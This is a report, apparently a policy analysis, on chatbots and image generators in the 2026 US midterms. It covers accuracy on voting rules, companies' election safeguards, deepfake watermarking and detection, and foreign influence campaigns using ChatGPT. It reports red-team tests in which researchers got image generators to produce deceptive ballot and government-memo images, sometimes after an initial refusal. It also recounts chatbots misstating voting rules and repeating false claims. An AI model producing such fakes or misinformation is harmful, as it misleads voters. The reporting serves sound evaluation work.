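Each model gave 150 answers, so the order of the bottom four in English could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the top two is too wide to be. Meta's figures are less comparable because the researchers had to type the questions into its chatbot by hand. They reached the other five models through a connection meant for software developers, which may lack the election safeguards in the public apps. They also chose states with recent rule changes and disputes, so the national error rate is probably lower.

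States United's results look much better. In autumn 2025 its researchers found verifiable errors in 6.9 percent of Google's AI answers and 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's. In January and February 2026 they found none in 402 responses. The two rounds are not fully comparable, because the first covered three basic questions in six states and the second covered a wider set in three states. Google also switched many of its responses to bare lists of links during the second round. These lists made up at least 79 of the 402 responses and contained no sentences to check for errors.

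A chatbot that passes a test with no errors may still give many wrong answers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company asks its chatbot 200 independent questions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 200 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^200. For *p* = 1.5 percent, that chance is about 5 percent. The test therefore rules out error rates above roughly 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. Across 10 million answers, an error rate of 1.5 percent means 150,000 wrong ones. To rule out error rates above 0.1 percent with the same confidence, the company would need to ask about 3,000 questions and find no errors.

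Real test questions are also rarely independent. A chatbot that gets a registration deadline right will probably get it right again when a tester rewords the question, so the second answer adds little evidence of its accuracy. Errors also tend to cluster, so a chatbot with a low national error rate could still often be wrong about a state that changed its law in the spring.

Chatbots have clearly improved since 2024, though the tests differ too much to measure by how much. In a 2024 study by the AI Democracy Projects, expert raters judged about half the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One Meta model answered that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. Four of five chatbots told Nevada voters that registration closed weeks before Election Day, PBS reported, though the state had allowed same-day registration since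 2019.

### Answering or referring

A company could avoid these errors by having its chatbot decline every voting question and link to an official website. In 2024 the large companies partly did this. Google restricted election answers in Gemini and in its AI search summaries. When people asked ChatGPT where or how to vote, OpenAI (2024) had it direct them to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State.

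The main argument for referring voters to the election office that sets a deadline is that it also publishes the deadline, so any change appears there first. A referral also helps when the rest of the response is wrong. States United considers referrals the most important measure of how useful a response is to voters, and found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in only 39.4 percent of its responses. The figure was 88.2 percent when the question was where the nearest polling place was, which ChatGPT could hardly answer without the voter's address.

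Some voters, however, will not follow the link, or will find the official page hard to read. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that one has to ask "what is the alternative", since few voters will spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. He said that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over a chatbot, but that chatbots had since become more accurate. A plain answer may also help a voter more than a link if she doesn't know the official term for her problem.

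Google's change in February 2026 was an unintended test of referring voters to other sites without answering their questions. Its AI summaries had averaged about 225 words and 3.7 links, while the new responses had nearly ten links and no explanation. States United scored the new responses at zero for directing voters to a state election site. That seems harsh, because the lists from its signed-out sessions contained an average of 1.6 links to state government pages, but voters had to work out which links to trust. States United also asked Google's AI why the format had changed and reported that the reply mentioned making search more profitable. This is weak evidence, since a model's statements about its developer's motives are unreliable.

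A chatbot can combine the two approaches by answering from a maintained database and putting the official link beside the answer. The answer alone is nearly always enough when a voter asks for the date of a general election. The link matters more for a voter who has missed a deadline or lacks identification, because the models in the June test were most often wrong about the conditional rules that cover these cases.

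### What the companies did for the midterms

Three of the companies used the same source, Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles voting information with state and local election officials. Using one careful supplier should reduce errors, but a mistake in its data could appear in several products at once.

OpenAI changed its product the most. It announced the partnership on May 27, as Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) confirms. In an October 20 update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the data was now available in ChatGPT in the United States, across languages, with registration rules, deadlines, voting locations and links to official sources. Live vote counts from the Associated Press were to follow once polls closed. News of the four Democrats' letter came out the same day, but OpenAI had evidently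 been preparing these changes for months.

OpenAI's announcement gives no accuracy figures for these answers. GPT-5.5's 89 percent score in June predates the new data, so it can't show whether the partnership helped. Registration had also closed in some states by October 20, so the data could no longer help anyone there who had missed the deadline.

When users of Anthropic's Claude app ask about registration, polling places or election dates, a banner separate from the chatbot's answer directs them to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service, so they can find official information even if the chatbot's answer is wrong. Anthropic also published more test results than its competitors. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that two models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, searched the web for 92 and 95 percent, respectively, of more than 600 questions about the midterms. In a separate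 test of 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests, they responded appropriately 100 and 99.8 percent of the time.

Anthropic concluded from the first test that people asking about the midterms were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But in the June results, Sonnet 4.6 with search available gave accurate and complete answers to only 64 percent of the English questions. Those questions were harder than many that voters ask, and the researchers did not use the Claude app, where voters would have seen the banner. Even so, a model can search and still give Arizona's old deadline.

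Google had moved away from its 2024 restrictions. In September, Richardson's *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) announced that official polling locations and deadlines would appear in Google's AI search features and the Gemini app. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), published the same day, said the Gemini feature was coming "soon". Google's announcement included no test results.

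The other three had published much less by June, when Bernard (2026) compared the companies' plans in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. Meta's election statement covered its social media services but described no safeguards for its Meta AI chatbot. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, ran an election hub in 2024 with data from Democracy Works and the Associated Press. Democracy Works counted nearly four million page views there in two days, but the hub was inactive in June 2026. This is a fairly clear case of backsliding, unless Perplexity restored the hub before November.

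Bernard found no clear elections policy at xAI. In 2024, the company's chatbot, Grok, falsely told users that Kamala Harris could not head the Democratic ticket, as Clapman (2024) recounted in *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information*. In the June test, however, Grok did about as well as Anthropic's model on ordinary voting questions. A published policy therefore seems to be a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy.

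### Conspiracy theories and AI-made media

Chatbots do better against well-known falsehoods about elections. The Brennan Center tested six chatbots between February and August 2026 and published the results that August as *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* The researchers based their prompts on the biographies and social media feeds of people who deny election results, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). All six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens, even when the researchers pressed them.

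The details were less reliable. When the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude rejected the idea and described the checks that make it implausible. But it added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. The error is small, but a voter who later sees a count without observers might mistake it for fraud.

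De la Fuente and colleagues found much the same with 300 leading questions in English. The models refuted the false claim in 91 percent of their answers and affirmed it in only 4 percent. A language model scored the answers, and analysts checked a 5 percent sample. The same six models had given accurate and complete answers to only 71 percent of ordinary voting questions. They probably did better on the leading questions because journalists have debunked the stolen-election story thousands of times, while a new rule on absentee-ballot witnesses in Minnesota gets hardly any coverage. Five of the six models failed to refute the claim when the questions were about collecting other people's ballots in North Carolina, a less settled subject.

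When a falsehood is new, chatbots have no fact-checks to draw on. On October 20 a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which linked the video to Russia. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time.

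The Brennan Center's other main finding was that most chatbots failed to identify fake election media, even images they had generated themselves. Its researchers asked AI tools to make deceptive election images, video and audio, and every tool did. They then gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. A California law later took effect that requires companies to put provenance data, which records how a file was made, into AI-generated images. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that when the researchers tested again, most chatbots did not check for this data.

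In a poll described by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43 percent of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, named fact-checking as a purpose. If a voter uploads a photo of a fake notice that her polling place has closed, the chatbot may tell her the notice is real, even if it has the correct polling hours from Democracy Works. She would be safer asking where to vote instead of uploading the photo.

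### Political bias and the letters from Lawler and Gottheimer

On May 13, 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to seven AI companies (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and X). Like the four Democrats in October, they were worried about inaccurate voting information, but they were also worried about political bias. According to MeriTalk, they wrote that when one system answers tens of millions of people, "a small bias in either direction can shape voter perception".

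They gave the companies 30 days to explain what data they trained their models on, how they judged its partisan balance, and how they caught errors about candidates before users saw them. They asked whether anyone had audited the models' answers about federal candidates, and whether the companies would publish the findings before November. They also wanted the companies to include sources and a confidence indicator in political answers, set up a procedure for correcting errors that campaigns reported, and promise not to rank official campaign websites lower.

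Publishing the audits would have helped outsiders most. The requests about campaigns have more drawbacks. A candidate's website is the best source for her own positions but a poor one for her opponent's record. A correction procedure that fixes real mistakes also lets campaigns lobby for more favorable answers.

Bias is also harder to test than accuracy. A tester can look up a registration deadline, but no official source lists the balanced answer to a question about immigration. Anthropic instead compares how a model responds to prompts from different political sides. A model scores badly if it defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence. Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent. A model could do well on that test and still steer an undecided voter who asks whom to vote for. McQue reported just before the election that chatbots were recommending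 candidates.

Answers may also depend on who is asking. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studying this during the campaign told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*). After the vote, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) listed reliability among the fundamental questions that remained.

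The companies replied to Lawler and Gottheimer. In a second letter, dated July 7 and published by Rep. Lawler's office (2026), the two lawmakers wrote that the companies had acknowledged both their progress and the limits of voluntary safeguards. The letter's evidence of harm still came from the 2024 tests, in which raters judged 13 percent of answers biased. The models tested were more than two years old by then, and newer ones made far fewer factual errors.

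The July letter went to the Justice Department, the Federal Election Commission, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. It urged them to prepare together for AI-related threats to the midterms and to learn how the companies tested their models.

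## Preventing and labelling deceptive AI images, audio and video

Unlike a chatbot's mistake about a registration deadline, a deepfake usually exists because someone asked for it, so companies have to design safeguards for people who may try another tool when the first one refuses. An AI developer can decline the request or attach a signal to the file it produces. A social media company can check for that signal when someone uploads the file, then label the post, show it to fewer people or remove it. The platform can only read signals that developers chose to add, so it often misses files that were made without one.

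### Refusing to make the fake

A developer can block a request at several points. Software can screen the user's prompt before the model processes it, the model can be trained to decline, and another program can check the finished image before the user sees it.

Refusing to generate a deceptive file is the only safeguard that prevents it from existing, which matters most for audio. PolitiFact reported that a New Orleans magician made the fake Biden robocall of January 2024 in 20 minutes, for $1. Voters heard it over the phone, where no platform checks uploads and there is nowhere to put a label.

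A refusal covers only one company's product, however. Someone refused by one generator can try a competitor's, or download a free model and run it on their own computer, where no company sees the request. The developer also has to guess the purpose from the wording, and a satirist may type the same words as a fraudster. In the month before the 2024 election, OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two main presidential tickets. That count is hard to interpret because many of those users presumably wanted a joke, and it leaves out the requests that got through.

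Outsiders learn more by sending deceptive requests themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) found that Midjourney produced election disinformation in 65 percent of test runs, although its guidelines banned images meant to influence an election. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tried 20 prompts based on false news stories. Grok produced usable fakes for 16 of them, Midjourney for 9 and OpenAI's DALL-E for 2. The two tests used different prompts, so Midjourney's lower rate in NewsGuard's test doesn't mean it had improved.

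AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* points out that auditors also need a very large sample, because image generators' output is largely random. Many generators have no API for automated tests, so auditors have to type in the prompts by hand.

### The Brennan Center's October 2026 tests

In a Brennan Center study earlier in 2026, all six image generators tested produced fake election material. The images included a person stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a memo on federal letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported on October 22 that, in a repeat of the tests, only OpenAI had made real safety improvements.

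The table draws on Ahmed's account of the two rounds and on EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons instead |
| Gemini (Google) | Put a visible watermark on its images | More realistic images with no visible watermark; an invisible one remained |
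| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on postal voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fake election material | Little change |

The title overstates these results. Two of the six products got worse, one got better and three stayed about as poor as before. Gemini's decline also had less to do with whether it would produce the picture than with how easily a viewer could recognise the picture as AI-made.

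The details are more useful to a developer than the ranking. In the spring, the slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo but offered a copy labelled as fictional, then refused to remove the label. The faster version removed it on request. By October, the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused outright. OpenAI evidently had a workable rule in the spring but failed to apply it across ChatGPT.

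Some refusals were partial. When the researchers asked for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, a tool from Runway, a video and image company, drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Another company's tool then put the ballots back. One of Grok's responses to the researchers included the line "Election disinformation isn't listed in disallowed activities". Chatbots are an unreliable source on their developers' rules, but xAI could clear this up by publishing an explicit rule on election disinformation.

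OpenAI had announced its cartoon rule that same week. The rule applies to images that show election interference or might discourage people from voting (Pearl, 2026, *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*). Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of elections, told CNET that the company wanted to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" while still letting users make social commentary.

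Pearl, writing for Gizmodo, tested the rule by requesting an image of someone secretly destroying ballots. ChatGPT first drew a cartoon, but produced a realistic version later in the same conversation. When CNET's reporter ran a similar test, ChatGPT refused at that point. Gemini refused Pearl's request altogether, although it had become more permissive in the Brennan Center's tests. A handful of attempts can't show how often either product fails, but they show that two people making similar requests could get different answers. OpenAI had not replied to Gizmodo's request for comment when the article appeared.

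In the last week of October, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases. This need not contradict the Brennan Center's findings, because the Brennan Center's prompts were mostly about ballots, official documents and voting, which the cartoon rule covers. A realistic picture of a candidate doing something disgraceful may well fall outside that rule.

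Meta AI's results also depended on the request, which a single score for "election safety" would hide. In August the German fact-checkers at CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for images imitating real news outlets' social media posts, with eight invented claims that included election fraud and the chancellor's resignation. PCWPlus' *Egyetlen AI chatboton kívül egyiknek sincs különösebb problémája az álhírgyártással* reported that only Meta AI resisted, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot failed the test. Two months later Meta AI was one of the two products that had got worse in the American tests.

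### Provenance data

If the generator does make the picture, its developer can attach provenance data, a record of how the file was made. Many companies use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The record names the tool and can list later edits. The company's software computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and digitally signs the fingerprint and the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if someone has since changed the picture or the record.

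A valid seal shows who vouches for the record and that the file has not changed since it was sealed, but not that the scene is true. If a foreign intelligence service filmed an actress posing as a county clerk, a camera that supports the standard would correctly record that it had filmed her, even though the scene was staged.

The record usually fails because it gets separated from the image. It is attached to the image rather than part of the picture, so a screenshot doesn't capture it. Many services also discard attached data when they compress an upload. A missing record means very little, because most genuine photographs never had one and some AI tools don't add one.

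In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with provenance data to eight social media services to test whether they would label it. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. Several of the companies had promised in the 2024 Tech Accord to work on this problem. They did not need to detect the fake themselves, because the provenance data recorded the video's origin.

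Even when the record survives, some person or program has to read it, which most of the chatbots in Ahmed's test did not do.

### Watermarks

A watermark can, in principle, survive a screenshot because it is part of the picture. A visible watermark is a logo or a line of text. The generator adds an invisible one by making changes across the whole image that are too small for a person to notice, in a pattern that matching software can find. Developers can mark video frames and sound similarly.

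Someone scrolling through a feed can see a visible watermark without checking for it, but whoever posts the image can crop it out. An invisible watermark is harder to remove but helps only people who check for it. When Google dropped Gemini's visible watermark and kept the invisible one, it therefore removed the mark that ordinary voters might have noticed, with little effect on fact-checkers.

On October 7, Google made it easier to check for its invisible watermark, SynthID, by opening a website, SynthID.com, where anyone with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account can upload an image or video. Novak (2026) explains in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the watermark survives cropping and ordinary editing. But only Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao used the watermark at the time.

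A positive result is therefore good evidence that one of their tools made or altered the file, but a negative result is only weak evidence that the file is genuine. When Gizmodo uploaded a fake picture of Donald Trump made with Grok, the site found no SynthID watermark and displayed a warning that a company outside the scheme might have made the image. Novak worries that many people will see "not detected" and conclude that the picture is real.

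Chatbots can correctly detect an AI image but mislead users when explaining the result. Gizmodo used Google's tools to make a picture of Trump and Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, on a golf course with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified the image as AI-generated or edited, but its answer also described it as a genuine photograph from March 2024 with the mascot added. Gizmodo could find no such photograph. A voter who relied on that answer would have thought that the meeting was real and only the mascot was fake.

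Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, which it introduced in July 2026 with a new image generator. The company said the watermark would survive cropping, compression and screenshots. Vyas and Davis (2026) tested this claim for Reuters in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*. Meta's detector recognised all 40 original images, according to Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*. After the reporters cropped the images to a half or a third of their size, it missed more than half. Clubic's *Meta a créé un outil pour détecter les images générées par IA* (2026) reports that it still recognised 45 percent.

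People often crop pictures to fit a phone screen, so this failure can happen in normal use, without anyone trying to evade detection. A company that tests only its unedited originals would miss the problem and report a perfect score. Meta described the detector as a preview and may have improved it before November.

### Detection on upload

A platform can first check a file for the signals that developers attach. Meta's election plan describes using such signals, including C2PA data, to label AI-made posts. For files without any signal, the platform needs a detector that analyses the image or sound itself. Developers train it on large numbers of genuine and AI-made examples until it picks up statistical differences between them. The detector gives each new file a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before it acts.

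A detector's score is weaker evidence of how a file was made than a watermark is. Detectors tend to do worse on output from generators that were not in their training examples, and compression can erase the small traces they rely on. According to the Brennan Center's (2025) evaluation of the accord's signers, Adobe, which makes Photoshop, considered the detection technology of the time ineffective and concentrated on provenance data instead.

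Even a detector that scores well on tests can be wrong about most of the posts it flags, because genuine posts far outnumber fakes.

In this example with invented numbers, people upload 10,000 videos to a platform, and 1 in 100 is fake. The platform's detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine videos.

| | Uploaded | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
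| Fake | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Genuine | 9,900 | 495 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 | 9,415 |

Of the 585 flagged videos, 90 are fake, or about 15 percent. If the platform removed every flagged video, it would take down more than five genuine videos for every fake.

The company can require a higher score before flagging a video. Suppose the detector then catches only 70 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of the genuine videos. It would flag 70 fakes and about 10 genuine videos, so about seven in eight flags would be right, but it would miss 30 fakes instead of 10. A company might reasonably use the lower threshold to choose videos for human review and the higher one for automatic labels, but it would need enough reviewers to watch the 585 videos flagged at the lower threshold.

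The same detector is much more useful to a newsroom, because journalists usually check a file when something about it already looks wrong. If half of the files they check are fake, about 95 percent of the files the detector flags would be fake. To judge a company's claim that its detector is "90 percent accurate", one also needs to know how often it flags genuine items and how common fakes are where people will use it.

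Even a perfect AI detector would correctly let through false claims spread by ordinary text or photographs edited without AI. PolitiFact found that AI did not drive the spread of two major false stories in the weeks before the 2024 election, one of them the invented claim about people eating pets.

### Labels and belief

Labelling is the mildest action a platform can take on a post it decides was made by AI. A label is quicker than a fact-check because it can be accurate even if nobody has checked whether the post is misleading. It also gives viewers less information, since the same label could appear on an AI-made drawing of a polling station with the correct opening hours and on an AI-made notice falsely saying the station is closed.

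Platforms seem to miss most of the AI-made posts that they should label. In an audit in autumn 2025, the publication Indicator put 516 such posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled about 30 percent of them. The posts weren't a random sample of what users see, so the overall share that platforms label could be higher or lower, but systems that worked as advertised would have labelled far more of the test posts.

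Labelling only some AI fakes could do some harm. In experiments published in 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put a warning on some false news headlines and left others without one. People believed the headlines with warnings less, but they became somewhat more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked those and found nothing wrong. If viewers treat AI labels the same way, a platform that labels 30 percent of fakes may make the other 70 percent a little more convincing.

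Labels can also reduce belief in things that are true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi published two experiments in 2024 with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times as large an effect. An election office could therefore lose some readers' trust by labelling an AI-generated illustration in a correct notice about early voting.

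Both sets of experiments used headlines, and people may react differently to a video of a county clerk speaking. The results still suggest that a label should say what is wrong when the company knows. For example, a voter can act on "This polling place is open until 8 p.m.", but if the label only says "AI info", she still has to work out whether to go.

Politicians can also use public awareness of deepfakes as an excuse to dismiss real evidence. In July 2026, when a Fox News interviewer asked President Trump about images of missile fragments at a bombed Iranian school, Trump replied that they might be AI-generated. *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI* (Novak, 2026) reports that there was no evidence of this and collects other examples. Labelling fakes does little to address this problem. Provenance data on genuine recordings is more promising, because a county office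 that seals its video of the ballot count can later show when it made the recording and that nobody has altered it since.

Some viewers will ask a chatbot about an unlabelled post. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake content circulating online, both before and after the charity had published articles correcting it.

### Reducing reach and removing posts

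A platform can go further and rank a post lower, so that it appears in fewer feeds, or remove it. After a removal, software can compare new uploads with the deleted file and block copies, though it may miss edited ones. These measures don't help people who have already seen the video, and removing it from Facebook doesn't remove copies on X or in private group chats.

Here the company needs a reason to remove a file other than how someone made it. For false voting information, the reason is often simple. If a video says that voting has moved to Thursday, Meta can remove it under its existing rule because the date is wrong, without having to prove that the clerk on the screen is a deepfake, which might take hours. A video that seems to show a worker tearing up ballots is harder to assess because it breaks a rule only if the event never happened, so someone has to call the county to find out.

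Wrongly removing a post or reducing its reach does more harm than wrongly labelling it. A genuine recording of a long queue or a broken voting machine is news, and removing it on the morning of the election hides a real problem while officials could still fix it. Reducing its reach has much the same effect and is harder for the person who posted it to notice and appeal. The illustration above is a strong argument for having a person check any post flagged only by a detector before the platform removes it or reduces its reach.

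Outsiders know little about how well the platforms do this. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reviewed Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok before the midterms and found, according to EconoTimes, that the companies had moved some election work from fact-checkers and trust and safety staff to automated systems and users. The companies disclosed little about how those systems worked or were tested, and researchers had little or no access. To judge a detector, an auditor would need at least the share of flagged posts that turned out to be genuine, and none of the six platforms has to publish it.

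### Satire, news and campaign speech

A developer could prevent most of these harms by refusing to depict any politician or election scene, but that would also block much legitimate work. Gemini's refusal to make Pearl's ballot picture would have stopped a satirist as well as a fraudster. It would also have stopped a reporter testing the safeguard, as Pearl was, or an election office preparing its staff for a likely fake. Pearl's article included the realistic image that ChatGPT made, but he found it plausible enough to add a watermark before publishing a larger version.

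OpenAI's cartoon rule is a reasonable compromise for scenes like that one. A cartoonist loses almost nothing, because a joke about ballot fraud doesn't need to look like security footage. The rule does weaken some satire that depends on looking real for a few seconds. Its main weakness in October was that ChatGPT did not apply it reliably.

Rules for AI versions of politicians' faces and voices are harder to set. Andrew Cuomo, the former governor of New York, used deepfakes of himself in a campaign video, which a ban on depicting politicians would have blocked. Robinson, a fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, wrote that Cuomo's campaign did not intend voters to think the video was real, but that it still risked muddling the truth. Anika Collier Navaroli, a Tow Center fellow who used to work in content moderation, objected that such videos normalise a technique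 that will be "really bad when used in malicious ways".

In the Massachusetts governor's race, the Republican Brian Shortsleeve released a radio advertisement in which a synthetic version of Governor Maura Healey's voice spoke lines she never said, some about the state's economy. Consent alone does not determine whether a campaign's imitation of its opponent is acceptable, since political advertising has long put words in opponents' mouths and actors have long done impressions. But a driver who hears only ten seconds of the advertisement may not realise it is an advertisement. Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* notes that disclaimers are weak safeguards once clips circulate without their context. A spoken disclosure at the end of a radio advertisement is easily lost this way.

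The case for strict rules is strongest for material about voting itself. Hardly anyone needs a realistic government memo about ineligible voters or a convincing notice that a polling place has closed, and those few people lose little if an AI tool refuses or produces a cartoon instead. Ahmed similarly recommends that companies treat election content with extra caution. A false picture of a candidate taking a bribe could do as much damage, but a developer that refuses every unflattering picture of a politician will also refuse much ordinary political humour.

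## Finding foreign influence campaigns and warning their targets

To find a foreign influence campaign, a company has to work out who is behind an account. It usually can't tell this from the wording of a post or a watermark in a picture. Investigators first notice that several accounts are connected, then try to identify who runs them. They then remove the accounts, tell others who can act, and publish their findings.

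### From a suspicious account to a public report

An investigation often begins with a single account or a tip. On a social media platform, investigators look for other accounts that share the suspect account's phone number, device or internet address, or that post the same links within minutes. Each clue is weak by itself, since genuine campaign volunteers also post the same link at the same time. Thousands of strangers may also share an internet address through a VPN, a service that routes a user's traffic through another location. Forty accounts with the same phone number, internet address and creation date are much harder to explain innocently.

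Login data and language may show which country an influence campaign's operators work from. Naming their organisation takes other evidence, such as a payment record or an employee's mistake, and companies can rarely prove that a government ordered the work. More clues about location don't help much with this. Persian prompts, an Iranian login and office hours that fit Tehran all suggest someone in Iran, but they don't show who pays that person.

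Removing the accounts is quick, but it alerts the operators, who can then open new accounts or switch to another company's model. A company that waits a few weeks may find more of the network, but the campaign continues in the meantime.

Other companies may have information that an investigation lacks. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes an Iranian campaign, some of whose websites Microsoft had already reported. OpenAI then found ChatGPT accounts writing articles for five websites and comments for more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. It banned the accounts and shared its information, and Meta confirmed that the Instagram account had an Iranian connection. OpenAI also receives leads from other companies. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a tip from WhatsApp for an investigation into fraudsters in Cambodia.

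Publishing a finding lets people outside these exchanges make their own connections. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier. OpenAI could make the connection because Anthropic's report was detailed. But operators also read these reports and can learn how investigators caught them.

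### What AI developers and platforms can each see

An AI developer can watch a campaign while its operators are still preparing it. A platform sees what they post and how people react.

| Evidence | AI developer | Social media platform |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and discarded drafts | Yes | No |
| Operators' reports to their managers | Yes, if they write them with the chatbot | No |
| Device and login data | For its own accounts | For its own accounts |
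| Posts written by hand or with another tool | Only if public | Yes |
| Hidden links between social media accounts | No | Yes |
| Number of people who saw a post | Only if public | Yes |
| Articles placed on news sites | By searching for them | When someone shares a link |

The most revealing evidence of an influence campaign can be its operators' office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to promote criticism of the United States. Their operators asked ChatGPT to write code that automated logins across several platforms and to polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. The platforms would have seen only the resulting accounts and posts.

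But an AI developer can't see what the operators are doing if they run a free model on their own computers. Marketing agencies and covert campaigns also both ask for batches of comments in several voices, so the developer may mistake an ordinary agency for a campaign until it finds out where the text ended up.

### The seven invented journalists

On October 8, 2026, less than four weeks before the midterms, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The report described one Iranian and one Russian campaign. In the Iranian campaign, which it called "Bogus Bylines", users in Iran had placed almost 100 articles in news outlets under the names of seven invented Western journalists.

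The operators reached ChatGPT through VPNs and wrote their prompts mainly in Persian, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles. They then had it adapt a draft to a particular outlet's submission rules and write a pitch email to the editor, according to Сизов (2026) in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, an article on a Ukrainian technology news site. They also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, and internal reports on their own work.

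The earliest article OpenAI found appeared in July 2025. Articles appeared more often after war broke out between the United States and Iran in 2026, and the latest is from October.

One of the invented journalists was Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly an American freelance writer. In September the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, ran a column under his name about the cost of the war. It came from PeaceVoice, a small liberal think tank in Oregon that had sent the paper material for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, told reporters that he rarely used PeaceVoice's columns because his readers were conservative, but this one struck him as thoughtful and not an attack on Trump. Because he knew PeaceVoice, he saw no need to check who Hoskins was.

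A fact-checker might have found little to correct in the column. Ahmed calls the articles fabricated news stories, but the ones that reporters located seem to be mostly commentary. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* lists headlines such as "The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent". A pacifist in Oregon could have written the same column honestly. The deception was in the byline, which hid from readers that the author was working from a country at war with their own.

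OpenAI could see the Persian prompts and the drafts on its own service, and could look for the seven names elsewhere. Outsiders can check some of what it found, although only OpenAI has the login records and prompts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes screenshots in which X listed Hoskins's account as connected through a "West Asia android app" and Instagram placed his account in Iran. OpenAI's public verification tool also identified his author photo as made with the company's software.

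According to Antoniuk, OpenAI counted roughly a dozen outlets that ran the operation's articles, while Сизов gives a figure of at least 20. Republished articles may account for the difference. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram. Those numbers describe only its possible audience, since most followers of a page never see any given article. The operation's social media comments drew few likes, views or replies.

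OpenAI rated the campaign four on a six-point scale of influence operations because it had placed material in established media, The Jerusalem Post reported. The rating reflects how far the material spread and doesn't measure whether it persuaded readers. The campaign is a weak example of election interference because its articles were mainly about the war and a smaller share of its comments dealt with American domestic politics.

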